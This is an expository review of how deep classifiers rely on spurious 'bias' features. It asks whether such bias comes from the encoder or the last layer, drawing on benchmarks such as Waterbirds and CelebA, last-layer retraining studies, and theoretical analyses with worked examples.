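# Entanglement of Bias and Core Features in Deep Encoders, and the Last Layer's Reliance on Bias Features

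## What are core features, bias features, the encoder and the classification head?

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by kind of bird, or online comments into toxic and harmless ones. It learns from labelled examples, which usually contain regularities that have nothing to do with the task. If most training photographs of gulls show the sea, the sea predicts the label "gull", and the network may come to rely on it. It will then do well on similar photographs but badly on a photograph of a gull in a ploughed field.

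*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which most images of a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Networks trained on these images use the drain as a shortcut and perform much worse on X-rays without one, even though a diagnosis would help those patients most.

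### Two parts, two places for a fault

A deep classifier has two parts, and a fault of this kind can sit in either. The *encoder*, or feature extractor, comprises every layer except the last. It turns an input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector e(x). The *classification head* is the last layer, usually a linear one, and it turns the feature vector into a score for each class. With two classes a single score is enough:

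score(x) = w · e(x) + b

Here w holds one weight for each feature, b is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class. In ResNet-50, an image network used for many of the results in this field, the feature vector has 2,048 entries. A two-class head of this form therefore has 2,049 adjustable numbers, while the encoder has more than 23 million. The head can only scale and add up the features that the encoder supplies.

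A *core feature*, such as the bird in a bird photograph, is a property of the input that determines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. A *bias feature*, such as the background, predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. In many papers the term is "spurious feature" or "shortcut" instead. In fairness research, the bias feature is often a "sensitive attribute" such as skin tone or gender.

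Whether a feature is core or bias depends on the task. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reversed the bird classification task by training a network to classify the background, which made the bird the bias feature. The network relied on the bird. Its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 77.4%, compared with 93.2% for a network whose training data paired birds and backgrounds evenly.

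An invented example shows how the two faults differ. Let c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let s be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose first that the encoder outputs two clean features, e(x) = (c, s), and that the head has weights (1, 3) and b = 0. The score is c + 3s, so the background always determines its sign. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2 and is classified as a landbird. Changing the weights to (1, 0) fixes this completely without changing the encoder.

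Suppose instead that the encoder supplies only one feature, the sum c + 3s. Its value is −4 for landbirds on land, −2 for waterbirds on land, 2 for landbirds on water and 4 for waterbirds on water. The two kinds of bird alternate along the line, so no choice of w and b can separate them, and the failure comes from the encoder. Real encoders have thousands of features, and experiments are needed to find out which of these cases they resemble.

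### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

Most of those experiments use a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes; the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. That gives 4,795 training images in four *groups*, where a group is all the examples that share both a label and a value of the bias feature:

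| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The groups that break the usual pairing, here the 184 and the 56, are the *minority groups*. (Anyone who checks these figures against Kirichenko and colleagues will find the same four sizes in an order that does not match their group labels, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, confirm that the 56 are waterbirds on land.)

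The ordinary way to train a network is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It adjusts the encoder and head together to minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the whole network and ℓ measures the error on one example. Small groups have little effect on this average. The waterbirds on land, for example, make up 1.2% of its terms. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right while misclassifying every bird in both minority groups.

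The usual measure is therefore *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest test accuracy over all groups. The background-only classifier scores zero. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% in its worst group, where random guessing would give 50%.

The network classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly. It had therefore fitted the 56 rare birds too, but in a way that did not carry over to new ones. Preventing such a close fit did not help ERM. Worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and to 6.7% with very short training.

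The training set is skewed, but in the validation and test sets each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set but has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Any method that trains on validation data therefore gets additional examples of these rare cases. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a practitioner who split off part of a skewed dataset for validation would not have these additional examples.

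The ERM baseline also varies considerably. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in Sagawa et al., 68.9% in Izmailov et al. and 74.9% in Kirichenko et al., all with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. A single change in the strength of the weight penalty lowered the last figure to 24.1%. An improvement of a few points therefore means little unless both numbers come from the same paper.

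### The other benchmarks

Three more datasets recur in this research.

*CelebA* contains photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the bias feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is only weak evidence for it.

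The task in *MultiNLI* is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "no", "never" and "nothing", and roughly three quarters of the training pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups.

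*CivilComments* consists of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The bias feature is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, including female, black, Muslim and LGBT. About 16% of the comments that mention one are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

For all four datasets Kirichenko and colleagues report how ordinary ERM training fares:

| Dataset | Label | Bias feature | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
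|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| MultiNLI | Relation of two sentences | Negation words | 82.8% | 65.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | 92.1% | 55.6% |

The CivilComments figure is the lowest over 16 overlapping groups, two for each identity. Other papers use a coarser version with four groups, so their figures are not comparable with this one.

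In all four datasets, relying on the bias feature lowers accuracy in some group, but not every shortcut does this. The chest X-rays include no healthy patient with a drain, so treating a drain as a sign of disease does not lower a network's accuracy on those data. Izmailov and colleagues therefore look for a network that also works when there is no drain, rather than one that ignores drains.

### One source of bias or two?

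Whether bias in real networks comes from the encoder, the head or both is less settled than recent papers on removing bias from medical classifiers suggest. These papers tend to treat "both" as the established answer.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude in their 2022 paper that worst-group performance depends on how well the encoder represents the core features and how much weight the head assigns to them. This is hard to dispute, because a network of the form w · e(x) + b consists only of an encoder and a linear head. The paper defines the quality of a representation as how accurately a new linear head can predict the core feature from the encoder's output. That accuracy can be low simply because the encoder captures the bird poorly, however it represents the background, so the claim doesn't address whether the encoder mixes core and bias features. In their experiments, specialised training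 methods outperform ERM mainly because they learn a better head, while the choice of architecture and pretraining has a large effect on the encoder.

The idea that encoders mix core and bias features gained support a year later. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear only beside benign ones. They froze the encoder, fitted a new head on data with equal numbers from each group, and found that some influence of the patches remained. They offered two possible explanations. Either the logistic regression used to fit the new head is not good enough at picking out the features that respond only to the lesion, or the spurious correlation has badly affected the encoder, which has not learned the core features well enough. Under the first explanation,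 the encoder need not be at fault. They also warned against extrapolating from the skin-lesion data and said that the heat maps they relied on might not be accurate.

Part of their evidence was that some single features respond to both lesion and patch. This does not show that the encoder is at fault either. In the notation of the bird example, suppose an encoder has the two features c + s and c − s. Each mixes bird and background, but a head that adds them gets 2c because the background terms cancel.

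*BMFT* (Xue, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for removing bias from skin-lesion classifiers. It drops the earlier caution and starts from the statement that bias typically has "two key sources": the entanglement of harmful and useful features in the encoder, and a wrong composition of those features in the head, which loses core information. Its introduction calls the entanglement "well understood" and cites Le and colleagues and one other paper.

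For the two sources, they cite Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. This is an odd choice, at least for the encoder, because Mao and colleagues report no entanglement. They argue that ERM already captures the core features well and that adjusting the last layer alone is enough to make a network fair.

The same research group extended its method in *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *SWiFT* repeats the two sources in almost the same words but credits them to Le and colleagues instead of Mao and colleagues. It also changes the second source slightly, to the head weighting bias features too highly. The second source was originally presented as one of two alternatives and hedged twice, but within two years it had become a premise.

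The premise could be true even without a proper source, but neither paper tests it directly; each tests a method built on it. The nearest thing to evidence in Xue and colleagues is a comparison on Atlas, a set of skin images, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They measure AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method, which also alters the encoder, reached 0.876, while adjusting the last layer alone reached 0.589. They infer from such results that a new head works only if the encoder has kept core features apart from bias features. In the 2025 paper, which trained the starting network for longer and used five-fold cross-validation, the same two methods score 0.787 and 0.774. Because the gap shrinks so much under the new set-up, it is weak support for a general claim about encoders.

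Kirichenko and colleagues had already taken the opposite view, and more firmly. They write that the problem with spurious correlations is "not in the features extracted by the models" but in the weights that the head assigns to them, though they add in a parenthesis that the features could be better. Their main evidence is that an ordinary ERM encoder with a new head performs about as well as the best specialised methods. This result is strong but does not fully establish their conclusion, because an encoder can match those methods and still mix core and bias features to some degree.

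The two sides also looked at different data, so each could be right about its own networks. Kirichenko and colleagues drew their conclusion largely from the standard benchmarks and ImageNet, while the case for entanglement began with skin lesion data.

The dispute is unresolved, and the answer determines how much of a biased model has to be retrained. A developer with a small balanced dataset can repair a two-class ResNet-50 by refitting the classification head's 2,049 parameters if the head's weights are the only problem. If the encoder also contributes, some of the other 23 million parameters have to change too, without damaging the features that the classifier needs.

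## Does a network that relies on bias features still learn the core ones?

A new classification head can repair a biased network only if the encoder has learned the core feature. Two 2020 papers gave reasons to doubt that encoders do this. Both described networks that learned an easy feature and seemed to learn little about a harder one, even when the harder one predicted the label just as well.

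### Extreme simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces its decision boundary needs. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative ones on the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate in five bands along its axis.

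Their main synthetic dataset has 50 features, one linear and 49 5-slab, and each predicts the label perfectly. They also built an image dataset by stacking handwritten digits from MNIST on top of photographs from CIFAR-10. Images in one class show a zero above a car, and those in the other show a one above a truck.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label without changing anything else. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex features at once left the predictions unchanged and the scores behind them essentially the same. This held with 249 complex features and only one simple feature, and for four standard image networks on the stacked images.

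The complex features were not too hard to learn. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples, and one of the image networks reached 95.4% on cars and trucks alone.

Shah and colleagues also proved a result for a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, one of them a linear feature and one a 3-slab feature. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, which have barely moved from their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) summed up this line of work as showing that networks learn "only the simplest" features.

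### Suppressed features

Shuffling shows which features a network's output depends on, but it can't detect a feature that the encoder supplies if the head gives that feature no weight. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze a trained network, fitted a linear classifier to the activations of one of its upper layers, and measured how accurately this *decoder* recovered each feature of the input. They did the same with untrained networks for comparison, because even random weights pass on a good deal of information. In AlexNet, an early image network, a decoder recovered an object's colour perfectly before any training.

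Each of their images showed an object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less decodable than before training. Similarly, when shape and texture both predicted the label, texture became less decodable. In each pair, training favoured the feature that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

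In a second design, Hermann and Lampinen used 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature that a linear classifier can read. The other 16 carried a hard feature that depended on a combination of bits, none of them informative alone. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while the easy feature's match rate varied between 50% and 100%. At 80%, the network already relied more on the easy feature, although it predicted the label less accurately than the hard one. Decoders recovered the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones.

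A new head would not have helped these networks, because their encoders represented hardly any of the core feature. However, the networks had trained on only 256 examples, which is not many for learning a feature of this kind.

### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues came to a more hopeful conclusion in 2022. They made versions of the Waterbirds training set in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images, and a further version with plain grey backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-50 on each and tested it on normal images and on the same birds against grey:

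| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training data for the network in the third row had no waterbirds on land, and on normal images the network did worse than guessing in its worst group. With the backgrounds removed, it classified the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. The reversed task showed the same pattern. With the birds removed, networks scored about 93% on the backgrounds at all three levels of correlation.

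The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned any link between birds and scenery. Yet it scored 75.2% on normal images, about the same as the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery evidently lowers accuracy by itself, so a poor worst-group score does not prove that a network has learned a shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found why removing the background helps so much. On Waterbirds, the score for a whole image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A large background score can outweigh the bird's score, so removing the background leaves the class to be determined by the bird's score.

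However, a network can pass this test even if no new head would classify correctly using its encoder. In the earlier example, the encoder's only feature is c + 3s, the bird plus three times the background, which no linear head can sort correctly. If a grey background makes s equal to 0, the feature becomes c and the classification is perfect.

Decoding is the stricter test for this purpose. It measures how well a new linear head can predict the core feature while the bias feature is still in the image, and a repair that changes only the head depends on that ability.

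### Two images in one

Kirichenko and colleagues ran both tests on the *Dominoes* datasets, which are built like the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image is a handwritten zero or one and serves as the bias feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a seven or a nine in MNIST-MNIST, a coat or a dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a car or a truck in MNIST-CIFAR. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

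They trained a small network, ResNet-20, from random weights and took three measurements, each for the worst group:

- accuracy on normal test images;
- *core-only* accuracy, with the top half replaced by black;
- *decoded* accuracy on normal images, with a new head fitted to the frozen encoder's features on data with equal groups.

Core-only accuracy can make an encoder look worse than it is, because the black square can still influence the prediction. A handwritten one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so the network may treat black as a one and keep relying on the top half, a problem that decoding avoids.

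At 95% and 99% correlation, the networks did much better with the top half blacked out than on normal images. Decoded accuracy nearly matched that of a network trained and tested on the bottom half alone. One exception to the correlation in every hundred training images was enough for this, even with cars and trucks.

At 100% correlation, all three networks scored zero in their worst group on normal images. Decoded accuracy was still about 99% for sevens and nines and high for coats and dresses, but poor for cars and trucks.

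A control experiment in the paper's appendix supports counting only one of these three results as a success. Kirichenko and colleagues trained encoders on the top halves alone, which contain only zeros and ones, and then fitted new heads to classify the bottom halves. The heads reached 92.5% accuracy on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50%.

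At 100% correlation, decoded accuracy was clearly higher than the control's only for the network trained on sevens and nines. On coats and dresses it was comparable to the control's, so the high accuracy there is no evidence that the network learned anything about clothes. What it learned from telling zeros from ones may have been enough to separate coats from dresses. At 95% and 99% correlation, decoded accuracy was higher than the control's on all three datasets.

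Another experiment shows the decline in finer steps. In ColorMNIST, the classes are five pairs of digits and the bias feature is the digit's colour. A small network trained without any correlation between class and colour reached 94.5% accuracy on its worst group.

| Share of training images with the class's usual colour | Network's own worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy with a new head |
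|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

As the correlation rises, the network's accuracy collapses long before the encoder stops representing the digits. But the encoder does get worse as the correlation approaches 100%, so near that point both the encoder and the head contribute to the network's errors.

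### How much do the findings conflict?

Kirichenko and colleagues say their results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, who considered only perfect correlation and only the network's own output. For the stacked images they are right, and these two differences explain most of the conflict. If the digit always matches the label, a network can fit every training image without using the photograph, so learning about the photograph does little to reduce the loss. If one image in a hundred breaks the pattern, the loss on that image stays high until the network memorises it or learns something about cars and trucks.

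The explanation does not cover every result in the 2020 papers. In one synthetic experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature predicted the label with only 95% accuracy, while every 7-slab feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, although using the slabs would have given them 100%. Shah and colleagues did not try to decode the slabs from the hidden layers, so those layers may have retained some trace of them. Their theorem assumes perfect correlation, but it concerns the hidden weights as well as the output.

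Hermann and Lampinen's bit-string results are even harder to explain away, because the correlation is imperfect and the results include evidence from inside the network. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but claim that in many challenging practical problems the network learns the core feature well.

In all of these failures, the core feature is far harder to learn than the bias feature. The gap is extreme when the core feature is a slab or a combination of bits, and milder when it is a truck beside a handwritten digit. The gap may be smaller in the standard benchmarks. In CelebA, for instance, hair colour is probably no harder to learn than gender. High decoded accuracy on CelebA is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the core feature is subtle and the shortcut is obvious.

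### Did pretraining supply the features?

The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds. The encoder may therefore have been able to recognise birds before it was trained on Waterbirds, in which case the grey-background results are weak evidence of what a network learns from biased data.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this directly. They took a ResNet-50 with its ImageNet weights, did not train it on Waterbirds at all, and fitted a new head on validation data with equal groups. It reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, against 92.9% for an encoder that had also trained on Waterbirds. (Elsewhere in the paper the trained figure is 91.1%, averaged over three runs, so the true gain may be nearer three points.)

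ConvNeXt Large is a bigger network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. Its figures were 94.0% before training and 94.3% after. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning.

The objection is largely right for Waterbirds. The 94% on grey backgrounds mostly shows that training on biased data does not destroy bird features the encoder already had. This is still useful for repairing such a network, but it is a weaker claim than saying the network learned to recognise birds despite the bias.

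The objection does not extend to CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining a ResNet-50 encoder, each followed by a new head fitted on balanced data:

| Encoder trained on | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

An encoder trained only on CelebA reached 85.0% worst-group accuracy with a new last layer, compared with 39.8% with its original one. The encoder must therefore have learned about hair colour from the biased data. The same approach fails on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, which makes it hard to learn good features from scratch.

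Izmailov and colleagues found larger gains from training on CelebA and FMOW than on Waterbirds. FMOW contains satellite images labelled by land use or building type, and its bias feature is the region of the world. These images look very different from ImageNet photographs, and training on them made land use easier to decode from every network in the comparison.

The gain was even larger on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A new head on BERT-Base, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, reached 37.4% before the encoder was trained on MultiNLI and 73.8% after. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%. Pretraining was also necessary, since a BERT-Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4% with a new head.

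### Theory and the choice of optimiser

Theorists have since tried to derive when ERM learns both kinds of feature. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang et al., 2023) analyses a small two-layer network whose inputs contain a core feature, a bias feature and noise. The core feature disagrees with the label with a fixed probability α, while the bias feature disagrees with a probability β that varies between the sources of training data.

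They proved that if β is smaller than α on average, so that the bias feature is more reliable in training, the network learns both features, but the bias feature gains more at every step. They think this explains why networks can fail when conditions change but recover with a new head.

The theorem covers a favorable case. Both features are single directions that a linear classifier can read, so neither is simpler than the other, and the main version of the proof uses a linear network. The two features' errors are also independent, so each feature adds information that the other lacks, and a good classifier would use both.

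*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a much harder case. The inputs are strings of d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits are equal or different, so neither predicts it alone. The third bit is the bias feature, and it agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The network has two layers with the usual nonlinearity and is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples.

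The main theorem assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, so exceptions become vanishingly rare. The network is then trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut. Even so, it misclassifies almost all minority examples while classifying almost all majority examples correctly, and its hidden weights for the core feature stay small.

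LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that, if λ stays constant, the network eventually learns the core feature and keeps the bias feature, with the two in separate groups of hidden units. This fits the Dominoes results, where decoding a hard core feature failed at 100% correlation and worked at 99%. They have not yet proved this, and they note that repairing only the head assumes the encoder learns both features, which still lacked a theoretical justification.

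In both analyses the bias feature has an early advantage, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar advantage in another simplified model.

The training algorithm matters as well. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the network is slow to learn a feature that produces only weak gradients early on. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move almost as far as one with large gradients.

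In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with a simplified form of Adam on a two-layer network with two informative inputs. Gradient descent produced a straight decision boundary that used only one input, while the simplified Adam produced a bent boundary that used both. In their experiments on stacked digits and photographs, decoded worst-group accuracy was higher after training with Adam than with SGD. Kirichenko and colleagues used SGD for Dominoes, so the failure on cars and trucks may be partly due to the optimiser as well as the data.

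However, Adam does not reliably prevent the problem. Hermann and Lampinen's image networks were trained with Adam and still suppressed shape in favour of colour.

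## Why does the classification head give weight to bias features?

If an encoder outputs the core feature and the bias feature as two separate numbers, the classification head could give the bias feature zero weight, but ordinary training often gives it some weight anyway. One reason is that using the bias feature can lower the average error. Other reasons apply even when the core feature predicts every label correctly.

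### A worked example

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is c = y + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance v. The bias feature s is also +1 or −1 and has correlation r with y, so it matches the label in a fraction (1 + r)/2 of examples. The noise is independent of y and s. The head computes the score ac + bs, where the weights a and b are fitted by least squares to minimise the average of (y − ac − bs)².

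Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives two equations:

(1 + v)a + rb = 1

ra + b = r

The coefficients are averages over the data. For example, c² averages 1 + v, and the product cs averages r. The second equation gives b = r(1 − a), so the bias weight grows as the core weight shrinks. Substituting this into the first equation gives

a = (1 − r²)/(1 + v − r²) and b = vr/(1 + v − r²).

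When r = 0.9 (95% agreement, as in Waterbirds) and v = 1, the core weight is 0.16 and the bias weight is 0.76. If the bias feature matches the label, the two terms reinforce each other and the head is almost always right. If it does not, a positive example has an average score of 0.16 − 0.76 = −0.60. The head then classifies the example correctly only if noise raises the score by more than 3.7 standard deviations, which happens in about one in 10,000 such examples. Accuracy is therefore about 95% on average and about 0% in the minority groups.

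If the head is refit on balanced data using the same features, r is 0 and the weights on the core and bias features become 0.5 and 0. Accuracy is then about 84% in every group.

The first head has the lowest average squared error that any weights can reach on the skewed data, so poor optimisation does not explain it. Switching to the balanced head would lower average accuracy on that data by 11 points.

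The reliance also depends on the noise in the core feature. With r still at 0.9:

| Noise variance v | Core weight | Bias weight | Minority accuracy | Accuracy using the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 3% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.01% | 84% |

At v = 0.5, the core feature alone could classify 92% of each group correctly, yet the fitted head misclassifies almost the whole minority. At v = 0, the head gives the bias feature no weight for any correlation short of perfect.

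Least squares exaggerates the effect. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)). At v = 1, the best weights for this loss are 2 for the core feature and 2.94 for the bias feature, so the bias weight is about 1.5 times the core weight, compared with 4.7 times under least squares. Average accuracy is 96% and minority accuracy is 32%, still far below 84%.

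Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, derive a similar split for a model in which the label is a core signal plus noise, and the bias feature is the label plus noise of its own. If the core noise has three times the variance of the bias noise, the best training weights give the core feature a quarter of the total. (Core noise can also affect what the encoder learns.)

Noise matters here because it lets the bias feature provide information about the label that the core feature doesn't. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) also study noisy labels in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, but their bias feature is related to the label only through the core feature. It therefore adds no information beyond the core feature, so ordinary least squares with enough data gives it no systematic weight.

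In Waterbirds, the core feature that reaches the head is somewhat noisy, so v is above 0. The bird fully determines the label, but the head receives only the encoder's estimate of the bird, and even a new head fitted on balanced data misclassifies about 7% of the worst group. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because an ordinary network makes almost no errors on the training images.

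### Penalties on large weights

A penalty on large weights can make the head rely on the bias feature even when v = 0. Suppose training minimises the squared error plus λ(a² + b²). With r = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the bias feature. Because the penalty grows with the square of each weight, splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one.

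In this case the minority examples are still classified correctly, but the scale of the features matters. If the bias feature takes the values +B and −B with B large, a small weight on it has a large effect on the score and adds little to the penalty. As B grows, the two features' contributions to the score approach the formulas for a and b above, with λ in place of v. Penalizing the weight on a perfect core feature then has the same effect as noise.

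Bombari and Mondelli prove a general version for linear regression with Gaussian data. To measure reliance on bias features, they replace the core part of each input with an unrelated one, for example by putting a truck in front of a boat's usual background, and check whether the output still varies with the original label. With enough data, the penalty that minimises ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising as the penalty grows. Tuning the penalty for average performance therefore leaves the model with some reliance on bias features.

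They also analyse a model with a fixed random first layer and a trained linear head. When the first layer is very wide, this model behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty, even if its own penalty is zero. The hidden penalty comes from the first layer's nonlinearity, and its size depends on the activation function. In their experiments, two-layer networks trained on coloured digits, and on photographs of boats and trucks, relied on the bias feature even with little or no explicit penalty.

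This fits the Waterbirds results of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, in which a strong weight penalty made ERM much worse on the worst group. However, the theory assumes squared loss and a first layer that is not trained.

### Large margins and memorisation

The *margin* of an example is y times its score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights if a linear head can classify every training example correctly. Their direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1.

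*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why larger models can do worse on minority groups. An overparameterised model has more than enough capacity to fit all its training examples. In the paper's theoretical model, the input consists of a noisy core feature, an almost noiseless bias feature and a very large number of pure noise features.

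The classifier can memorise examples through their noise features. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so adding one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score and hardly any other. A classifier that uses the bias feature has to memorise only the minority examples, whereas one that uses the core feature has to memorise the fixed fraction of the training set in which noise has spoiled that feature. Each memorised example adds to the sum of squared weights, which the maximum-margin solution minimises, so that solution uses the bias feature if the minority is small enough.

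The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and that the noise in the core feature has a variance of at least 1. With enough noise features, the error in the worst group is then at least two thirds. The result does not cover a perfect core feature, because a classifier using one would have nothing to memorise.

Giving minority examples more weight in the loss does not help such a model, because the maximum-margin solution depends on the examples' positions, not their weights. Removing majority examples does change the solution. On CelebA, with the minority upweighted, the narrowest ResNet-10 had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image had errors above 60%. A large network trained on a subset of 3.4% of the data, with equal numbers of images from each group, had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

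There is also some direct evidence of memorisation in trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that are critical for fitting minority examples. Interfering with these neurons lowered minority accuracy substantially but majority accuracy very little.

### A perfect core feature with hard examples

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers fail on tasks that should be easy. They made five assumptions:

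- The core features predict every label correctly.
- Their distribution is the same in training and testing.
- The core and bias features are independent within each class.
- The bias feature takes only two values in training.
- The classifier receives the core and bias features separately.

In the simplest task of this kind, the core feature equals the label and the bias feature is +1 or −1, which gives four possible points. The maximum-margin solution gives the bias feature no weight, even when it has a 99% correlation with the label. Correlation alone therefore can't explain why the classification head gives weight to bias features in real data.

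Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the classification head gives weight to bias features because some examples are harder than others, and a large group contains more hard ones. In experiments on random features of handwritten digits, the weights needed to separate the classes grew with the number of examples. A classifier that uses only core features therefore needs larger weights for the whole training set than for the small minority alone. They call this gap a *geometric skew*.

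Suppose, for example, that the core feature always has the correct sign but is sometimes as small as 0.2 in the majority groups, while the few minority training examples all have values of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature must give it a weight of 5 to reach a margin of 1 on the hardest majority example, so its squared weight is 25. With a core weight of 5/3 and a bias weight of 2/3, every training example still has a margin of at least 1, and the squared weights sum to only about 3.2. This second classifier is the maximum-margin solution, but it misclassifies any new minority example with a core value below 0.4, which the core feature alone would classify correctly.

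The general theorem depends on q, the ratio of the weight size needed to fit the minority to the weight size needed to fit the whole training set, using only core features in both cases. With a bias feature of ±1, the bias weight lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1. If q is below 1/16, the bias weight is above 0.5, so reversing the bias feature lowers an example's margin by more than 1, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. As the groups become equally hard to fit, q approaches 1 and the upper bound falls to zero.

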